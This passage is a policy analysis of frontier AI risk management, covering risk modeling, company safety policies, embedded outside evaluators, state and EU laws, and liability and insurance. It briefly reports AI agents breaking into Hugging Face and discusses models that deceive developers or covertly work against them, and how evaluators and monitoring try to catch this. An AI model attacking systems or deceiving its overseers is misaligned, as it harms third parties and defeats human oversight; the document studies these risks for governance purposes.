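*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts and reports no consensus on best practice. Jackson, Raman and colleagues think current methods cannot handle the number of interacting variables that AI risk involves. Several of them work on such methods themselves, at SaferAI and elsewhere.

A particular weakness of these estimates is that they can leave out important scenarios. All nine of SaferAI's cyber scenarios have human attackers. In December 2025 Murray and colleagues acknowledged that AI agents might start attacking targets in new ways, but thought this was probably a fairly small part of the risk for the next 12 months. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Their judgement may still be right if we count only the damage, which was small compared with the yearly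 cost of ordinary cybercrime. But anyone who had relied on the nine scenarios would have been unprepared for that attack.

Attackers, unlike the parts of a reactor, can also respond to safeguards. A criminal who finds one method blocked will try another. A model based on last year's attacks may therefore overestimate how much a new safeguard will reduce the risk.

The best reply to a company that refuses to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is that its decision to release a model depends on that probability. Suppose a new model would bring society $5 billion in benefits, and the catastrophe its makers fear would kill a million people. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $13 million per death, the loss would be $13 trillion. If the company weighs expected benefits against expected losses, it should release the model only if the chance of causing the catastrophe is below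 about 1 in 2,600. If it releases the model without estimating the chance, it is still acting as if the chance were that low.

The decision therefore depends on a judgement about probability, but a calculation may not improve that judgement. An estimate can do harm if managers forget how uncertain it is or adjust the assumptions until it falls below a limit. A faulty risk model can also make large bets look safe, as JPMorgan's did in 2012. A company can follow rules that do not require a probability, such as aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

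Explicit estimates are useful mainly because other people can find their mistakes. If one expert thinks a step has a 1% chance of success and another thinks 30%, they know what to investigate. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage from cybercrime and no rise follows, the modelers have to explain why. Checking predictions against outcomes works well for common attacks, but for an event that would kill a million people, researchers can check only the earlier steps, such as whether novices succeed at the laboratory work.

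### Comparing safeguards and certifying safety

Comparisons between safeguards can be useful even when the estimated total is badly wrong. In the worked example, a safeguard that cuts the chance of the third step from 0.2 to 0.05 prevents three quarters of successful attacks, whether the true total is 0.018 a year or 81 times higher or lower. A company could have good reason to prefer it to a safeguard that halves the chance of another step, without knowing how dangerous its model is overall.

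Even this comparison can fail if attackers have another route. Suppose they could complete the third step another way, with a 0.15 chance of success. They would switch to that method, and the safeguard would prevent only a quarter of successful attacks. Analysts should therefore look for alternative routes before they rank safeguards. Professional security testers are probably better at finding these routes than people who build risk models.

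Risk models can also help researchers decide what to measure next. If experts agree about three steps in a risk model and disagree widely about the fourth, studying the fourth will narrow the overall range of estimates most. That study would be a better use of money than another test of something AI models are already known to do well.

Certifying that a model is safe requires much more, because the total itself has to be right. Suppose a regulator allowed no more than one successful attack in 1,000 years. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 81, a company would need a best estimate of one attack in 81,000 years to be confident of meeting the limit. Even that estimate would cover only the kinds of attack that somebody had thought to include.

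## Which of these controls do frontier AI companies have?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published policies for preventing AI catastrophes, and most rely on capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The policies are much vaguer about how much danger is acceptable after the safeguards are in place, whereas nuclear regulators and banks set limits on it.

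### What a capability threshold leaves open

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find ways past the filters, and security against theft of the model when a model reaches CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, has two levels. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI can keep its existing safeguards if a new model stays below a threshold. It did so in August 2026, for example, after finding that two updated GPT-5.6 models were below "High" in their ability to improve AI.

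A capability threshold determines when a company must add safeguards, but it doesn't limit the risk itself. Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to get a model's help with a weapon, and a filter stops 99% of them, so ten succeed. If attempts rise to 10,000, then 100 succeed, although neither the model nor the filter has changed. The capability threshold wouldn't require the company to act, but a cap of ten successful attempts a year would require it to improve the filter until it stopped 99.9%.

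The advantage of thresholds is that a company can use them now, without the very uncertain estimates that a cap on risk would require.

### Eight controls at five companies

In the table below, "present" means that a company has the control in roughly the form that older industries use, and "partial" means that it has a weaker or narrower version. "Absent" means that the company's policy deals with the matter but uses something else. "Not disclosed" means that the company's public documents don't show whether it has the control.

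| Control | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance threshold | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| Risk model | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Published residual risk | Partial | Present | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Independent risk officer | Partial | Partial | Partial | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
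| Internal audit | Not disclosed | Partial | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Outside audit | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Not disclosed |
| Authority to stop a release | Present | Partial | Partial | Partial | Not disclosed |
| Incident reporting | Partial | Partial | Not disclosed | Partial | Not disclosed |

Anthropic's marks are based on its July 2026 policy. The other four companies' marks are based on 2025 policies, so some may not reflect what those companies do now.

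Four of the companies express their tolerance for risk in words rather than numbers. OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind requires an "acceptable" level of risk, and Meta a "moderate" one. Anthropic weighs risks against benefits, and insists on containing catastrophic risk only in certain competitive situations. Under xAI's policy, a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in a test, which limits how often the model answers rather than the risk of harm. If each rewording of a dangerous question had an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, someone who tried 20 versions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

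The companies also focus on different disasters. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and handles the lower threshold in California's law in a separate document. An attack that killed 60 people would therefore fall outside the main purpose of Anthropic's best-known policy.

All five companies describe how a model could contribute to a disaster, but none publishes probabilities for the steps. Anthropic has gone furthest. The August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case that misaligned models pose little danger on eight claims, such as that models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden abilities, so outsiders can at least see what the conclusion depends on. The chapter that makes this case also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. The review may catch mistakes, but it is hardly an independent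 check on whether Claude is dangerous.

Anthropic is also the only one of the five companies rated "present" for residual risk. It has promised a report every three to six months on the risk left after safeguards, for each danger and overall. The others mostly publish test results for individual models. Meta's policy allows a release only if the remaining risk is moderate, so releasing a model implies that rating but doesn't show how Meta reached it.

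None of the companies has shown that it has a risk officer with the protection that banking standards call for. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about developing and releasing models, but under the policy the chief executive can still dismiss the officer. In October 2024 the company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He understood the models very well, but a bank would not normally choose someone with those ties to oversee its risks. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and Google DeepMind relies on councils of senior staff.

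For internal audit, Anthropic promises to regularly review how it carries out its policy. About once a year, an outside firm is to check whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. Staff can report violations anonymously, and the board receives a summary every quarter. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, have internal auditors, as large public companies usually do. Neither has disclosed whether those auditors examine its controls against AI disasters.

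OpenAI has the clearest authority to stop a release, because a safety committee of its board can delay one until the company has dealt with the committee's concerns. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on releases together and then inform the board. Anthropic's policy doesn't cover what happens if they disagree. xAI says it may shut a system down in an emergency, but has not made clear who could overrule its chief executive about a release.

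Several companies disclosed serious incidents in 2026, but they largely chose what to publish and when. For example, OpenAI had made 27 incidents public, compared with more than 80 in California's lawsuit.

### Anthropic's policy and the pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model only if the model was well below the capability thresholds or already had the required safeguards. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

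Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the promise to hold back regardless of what competitors did. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.0 also introduced the risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic (2026) presented as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

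Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If one careful company paused while the others continued, the least careful developers would determine the pace of development, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

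Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two cases, both involving AI that can replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must match their safeguards. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either case applies. It remains free to pause at other times, as Anthropic (2026) made explicit in April.

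Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, that Anthropic has abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged the company, including strict filters on biology, support for California's AI law and a delay to its Mythos model. These are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of revenue, but they don't replace a rule that would bind the company when it has much more to lose.

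Outside researchers have mixed opinions of the change. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, supports the added transparency and argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company would not keep. It also notes that the new documents rely largely on self-reporting, and warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

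Anthropic's reasoning is strongest against a long pause by one company. It is less convincing as a reason to have no fixed limit at all, because every company can make the same argument about its competitors. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The pauses of 2026 also show that one company can stop some of its work for days or weeks and remain at the frontier, though they are little evidence of what would happen in a year-long pause.

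If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside group that elects part of the board, must still both approve the risk report.

The public goals have had some effect. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one of them almost three months early by building an automated system to find ways past its filters on biological weapons. The system was meant to match or beat the outsiders who hunt for such weaknesses for rewards. Anthropic set this goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself.

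### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research enough to double the overall pace of progress. In autumn 2026 the company warned in a share prospectus that it might reach this threshold soon, and said that Claude had written more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, according to Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 the company told investors it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

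METR, an outside group, had already raised the possibility that Anthropic was late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had revised the definition of that threshold on July 8. Under the new definition, the threshold is not crossed if AI only makes up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. The company says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

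If a risk report on a model that has crossed the threshold leaves out information that outsiders would need, Anthropic must submit the full report to at least one outside reviewer. Once a model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic also plans to strengthen security and monitor its own AI development more closely. Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically require a halt, and whether Anthropic has to delay anything depends on what it knows about its competitors.

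### Safety cases before training

In September 2026 OpenAI said that safety cases should come before further frontier training runs. AI researchers have mostly discussed safety cases as a way to justify releasing a finished model, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so before anyone had to decide about release.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the older approach in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They come from safety assurance, the field that developed safety cases for industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Engineers in those industries start the safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until the system goes out of use. In most AI safety cases, in their view, the developer instead argues that a finished model is safe because it tested the model and found no serious problem. An aircraft engine is safe because of the decisions engineers made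 throughout its development, and testing is only one part of the argument for its safety.

Feakins and colleagues find other departures from established practice. One published outline cites evidence for its claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but doesn't explain why that evidence is sufficient. Another influential proposal recommends that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside the safety case, although safety authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have rejected risk cases. Feakins and colleagues conclude that AI companies cannot appeal to the record of safety cases in other fields without using the methods behind it.

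This criticism is fair, but an AI developer has less control over its product than an engine maker does. Nobody can yet design a model that is incapable of deception. However, developers can choose the training data, and Feakins and colleagues suggest changing it to limit a model's knowledge of weapons.

OpenAI's statement partly addresses the complaint, because a safety case written before training can influence how the company trains the model. Such a case can't include tests of the model, which doesn't exist yet, so it would have to rely on the behavior of earlier models, the isolation of the training computers, and monitoring. Outsiders can inspect the isolation and the monitoring. The case could also fail as the Nimrod's did, if its writers defend a conclusion they had already reached. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has objected that safety cases harm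 developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case means concentrating on collecting evidence from the start.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Apollo, a group that tests models for deception, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It stood to benefit, because it hoped to become such an evaluator, but the timing of the attack supports its argument.

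Some outsiders had more than late access even before the attack. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. xAI did not take part. The exercise lasted a month and covered only the danger that AI agents working inside the companies might act against them. METR also reviewed a chapter of Anthropic's February risk report, and for that review it could read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

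On September 12, Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report. The accord is voluntary and does not specify who would pay the evaluators or how much they could see.

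Anthropic acted first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody should do this work for a company with which they have other significant business. Anthropic took a more important step on October 15, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit.

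Six METR employees received Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture (the design of the models). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons, needs permission to publish.

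Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its independent evaluators to the resident examiners in large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The evaluators are there only because the company invited them.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

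- Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by reward, and examine its monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses late in training.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

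Apollo's terms are much more restrictive than METR's at Anthropic. Six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months. If OpenAI employees not on an approved list contact them, the Apollo staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

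OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. The restrictions on conversation matter more because OpenAI had dismissed three employees that autumn for mishandling company information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

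By the end of November, Anthropic had evaluators at work and OpenAI had signed agreements. Apollo's four-month project still had no known start date in mid-November, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, so it could not end before March 2027. METR's November 5 reports came from an earlier arrangement with Anthropic. Google, Meta and xAI had all signed the accord, but none of them was publicly known to have a comparable agreement.

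The November reports show both the value of such access and its limits. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders could hardly have established this alone. But Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot, which makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up too. He may be right, but the public then has to trust METR's judgement on the most important evidence.

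### What grades do outsiders give?

Two organisations have graded the companies' safety work. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on dozens of indicators, from safety tests to whistleblower protections. SaferAI scores companies' written policies against methods from older hazardous industries.

| Company | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | SaferAI rating, July 2025 |
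|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | 18% |

The two lists have the same leaders but rank Google DeepMind and Meta in a different order, partly because they measure different things. SaferAI's method would not detect whether a company ignores a thorough policy or takes good precautions that it never writes down. The index uses a wider range of evidence, but some of it comes from the companies themselves. For example, OpenAI reported in answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that several outside groups had tested early versions of its o3 model. The index's overall grades also combine very different scores. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people, which is the part of the index most directly related to extinction risk.

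The grades also depend on the graders' own views. SaferAI promotes numerical risk models and gives companies credit for using them. Someone who doubts the value of such models could reasonably give the same policies a higher score. The grades are also a poor guide to which company is safest now, because they predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the breaches of 2026 and the embedded evaluators.

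SaferAI's longer study from late 2025 is more useful than the ranking. It scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria, with results between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best practice already found in any of the policies would have scored 52%. Companies could therefore make up much of the shortfall by copying one another, but almost half of the marks were for practices that none of them had adopted.

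### Controls not adopted and controls nobody can build

A company deserves more criticism for lacking a control that it could set up next month than for lacking one that nobody knows how to build. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to tell these apart by sorting the field's problems into three kinds: a lack of scientific consensus, a poor fit between AI companies' practices and established risk management, and a failure to carry out what experts already agree on.

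Predicting misuse is partly a problem of the first kind, because a model's abilities change with the tools people connect to it and the instructions they give. But Ziosi and colleagues also find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Making such a list requires no scientific breakthrough, so the immaturity of the science is not a good reason for a company not to try.

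Their study leaves out how companies govern risk, which includes several of the controls in the table, but we can easily apply the same test to these. A risk officer whom the chief executive cannot dismiss, an internal audit team and a log of incidents all cost money and limit managers' freedom to some extent. Banks and airlines have had them for decades, and none of them depends on understanding how a model works. A company that lacks them has either chosen not to adopt them or not got round to it.

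No company today could produce reliable probabilities for an AI catastrophe, or prove that a very capable model is not deceiving its testers, however much it spent. Critics can reasonably ask for research on these controls and for larger safety margins, but not for the finished controls.

Companies could put only part of outside auditing in place now. Evaluators still lack agreed methods for deciding whether a model is dangerous, and they need years of practice to develop them. But they need only a company's permission to read its internal messages, speak to any employee and publish what they find.

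A company could also set a risk tolerance threshold tomorrow, for example by announcing that it will not accept more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of contributing to a million deaths, but it could not show that it was meeting the limit. Its managers would still be committed to a public position, and employees, investors and regulators could ask for evidence that the risk was below the limit.

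## Do law, liability and insurance fill the gaps?

An AI company may have to adopt a control it wouldn't adopt voluntarily, because a law requires it, an insurer insists on it, or a court could make the company pay for a disaster. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. None of these laws sets a maximum level of risk or requires a company to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

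### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

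The details are in a Code of Practice from July 2025. Companies don't have to follow the code if they can show they comply with the Act in another way. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on catastrophic risk.

Under that chapter, a company must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must model how each could lead to harm and estimate the probability and severity, in either words or numbers. It must also decide beforehand what would make a risk acceptable, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risk meets those criteria. Independent evaluators must test the model too, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The chapter also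 divides responsibility for risk among managers, risk staff and auditors, much as banks do.

On paper, the EU framework would supply more of the missing controls than any American law. Its main weakness is that each company writes its own acceptance criteria and can base them on capability thresholds, which do not limit the risk. The company must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model but can release the model without waiting for an answer. If the Commission later has serious concerns, it can order the company to restrict or withdraw the model, which could be a much stronger penalty than a fine.

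California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk, chooses safeguards and uses outside evaluators. The developer must follow this framework, but it can decide how much to commit to in it. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risk from models it uses internally.

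Its incident rules require a company to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Whether OpenAI had to report the attack would probably have depended on how that clause is interpreted.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and largely copies California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, which was the closest any of the three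 states came to setting a maximum risk.

Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern but adds annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors can check whether a company follows its framework, but a company with a weak framework could pass and still be dangerous.

| Law | Must the company assess the risk? | What must it publish? | Outside check | Maximum risk | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
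| EU AI Act and code | Yes | Summaries, where needed to manage the risk | Independent evaluation, with exceptions | Company's own criteria | No |
| California SB 53 | By the method in its own framework | Framework and a report on each new model | Must disclose, but need not use one | None | No |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | None | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Annual audit from 2028 | None | No |

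The maximum fines differ widely. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine up to $3 million for repeat violations. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis by Mowshowitz, puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A fine of 3% of its revenue in the year to September would be about $1 billion.

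### Federal attempts to override state laws

The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 a White House plan asked Congress to override such laws. The plan would stop states from regulating AI development or penalising developers when someone else uses their product illegally, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

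None of this is a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws, and that the privacy group EPIC thinks the commission lacks the power to do this. However, pressure can change state law before a court rules. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were undecided.

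The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which began as a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI.

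The version introduced in July would have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. On November 19, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed overriding only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte and that her new version adds audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

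The industry argues that without a single national rule, companies face conflicting duties. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports a trade group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general. It is a poor argument against frontier safety laws, because the three states' laws are so similar that complying with all of them should cost little more than complying with one.

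Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but opposes a three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). As of December 2, there was no comprehensive federal law.

Approval before release has had some support in Washington too. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* recounts reports from May 2026 that the administration was considering government clearance for certain frontier models, which one of its economic advisers compared to the approval of new drugs. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September does not require clearance. Anthropic asked for mandatory checks in late November, when it delayed training its next model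 (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*).

### Why liability weakens at the tail

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, even if no regulator knows which safeguards would work. But no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose that a safeguard lowers the probability of a disaster by $d$. If the disaster would do harm $H$ and the company is worth $W$, then

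$$\text{public benefit} = d \times H, \qquad \text{saving to the company} = d \times \min(H, W).$$

Suppose a company worth $100 billion could cause $1 trillion of harm, and a $500 million safeguard would lower the chance of this by 1 in 1,000. The safeguard would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, twice its cost. But the company can't pay more than it is worth, so the safeguard would save it only $100 million in expected payments. A company that cared only about money would not buy it.

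Liability can even favour the more dangerous of two designs:

| Design | Chance of disaster | Harm if it happens | Expected harm | Expected payment by the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | $100 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| B | 1% | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion |

Design B would do five times as much expected harm but cost the company half as much. Economists call a company "judgment-proof" when it can't pay the full damages it would owe. Its owners have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including their consciences and their own safety. A catastrophe might also ruin the company without any lawsuit, because customers would leave or the government would close it. In that case, the threat of damages adds almost nothing to the owners' incentive to avoid one.

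The numbers in this example are realistic. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Mowshowitz. At the official US value of $13 million per death, that would compensate for about 10,000 deaths. Investors expected the company to be worth more than $1 trillion, but its shares would collapse after a catastrophe. Cloud providers with contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars would claim the same money as the victims.

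Liability is therefore much better suited to the bottom of the legal range than to the top. An accident that killed 60 people would cost about $780 million at the same value per death, which the largest AI companies could easily pay. If a million people died, the companies could pay only about 1% of the cost.

To win a case under American law, victims would also usually have to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm, which is difficult if a terrorist used several AI models and a textbook. But courts can find a company careless even if it followed the industry's usual practice. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radio receivers, even though few tugboats carried them. A court could likewise decide that an AI company should have had an inexpensive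 control, such as a proper incident log, even if none of its competitors had one.

New EU rules on defective products, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, cover software and don't require victims to prove carelessness. This makes it easier to win a case, but a company still can't pay more than it owns. The White House plan would make it harder to hold AI developers liable for misuse under American law. Kierans and colleagues argue that developers should remain responsible for harm by others if their security was inadequate, as nuclear plant operators are.

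### Making companies pay before the disaster

One proposal is that the law require companies to insure against catastrophes they could not pay for. An insurer that covered the whole $1 trillion would charge at least the expected loss, so the safeguard in the first example would lower the premium by about $1 billion. The company would then buy the safeguard, which costs $500 million. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company and refuse cover if it was reckless.

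This requires an insurer that can tell how much the safeguard reduces the risk and could pay $1 trillion. American property and casualty insurers together hold a surplus of a little over $1 trillion, which also has to cover hurricanes, car crashes and everything else they insure. Compulsory cover for a smaller amount would still help victims and bring in an outside inspector, but the insurer would have no financial reason to care about losses above its limit.

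The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another remedy in 2024, which was punitive damages for near misses. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that the company can pay for, a court would add a penalty for the catastrophe that the same carelessness might have caused. If near misses happen with yearly probability $a$ and catastrophes with yearly probability $b$, the penalty for each near miss would be

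$$\frac{b \times (H - W)}{a}.$$

Suppose the company has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a near miss and a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of the $1 trillion catastrophe, and could pay only $100 billion of the damages. The penalty for a near miss would then be $9 billion, which the company could afford. Together with ordinary damages, the penalty would make the company's expected payments equal the expected harm.

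A court would need to know $b$ to set the penalty, and experts cannot agree on that probability. American courts would also have trouble imposing the penalty, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the ordinary damages. Under that guideline, a near miss that did $10 million of damage could lead to a penalty of about $90 million, a hundredth of what the formula requires.

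A large penalty for near misses would also encourage companies to hide them. American pilots report their mistakes to NASA partly because NASA cannot punish them. A workable penalty scheme would need to punish concealment much more severely than the near miss itself. It would still do nothing about a catastrophe that came without a near miss.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when companies did not want to build reactors because an accident might bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability and arranged compensation for victims. The compensation now comes in two layers. The first, which Kierans and colleagues describe as the limit, is the most insurance the industry can buy. The operator of each large plant buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors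 have to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. Together, the two layers provide about $16 billion. If that runs out, Congress has promised to consider further compensation.

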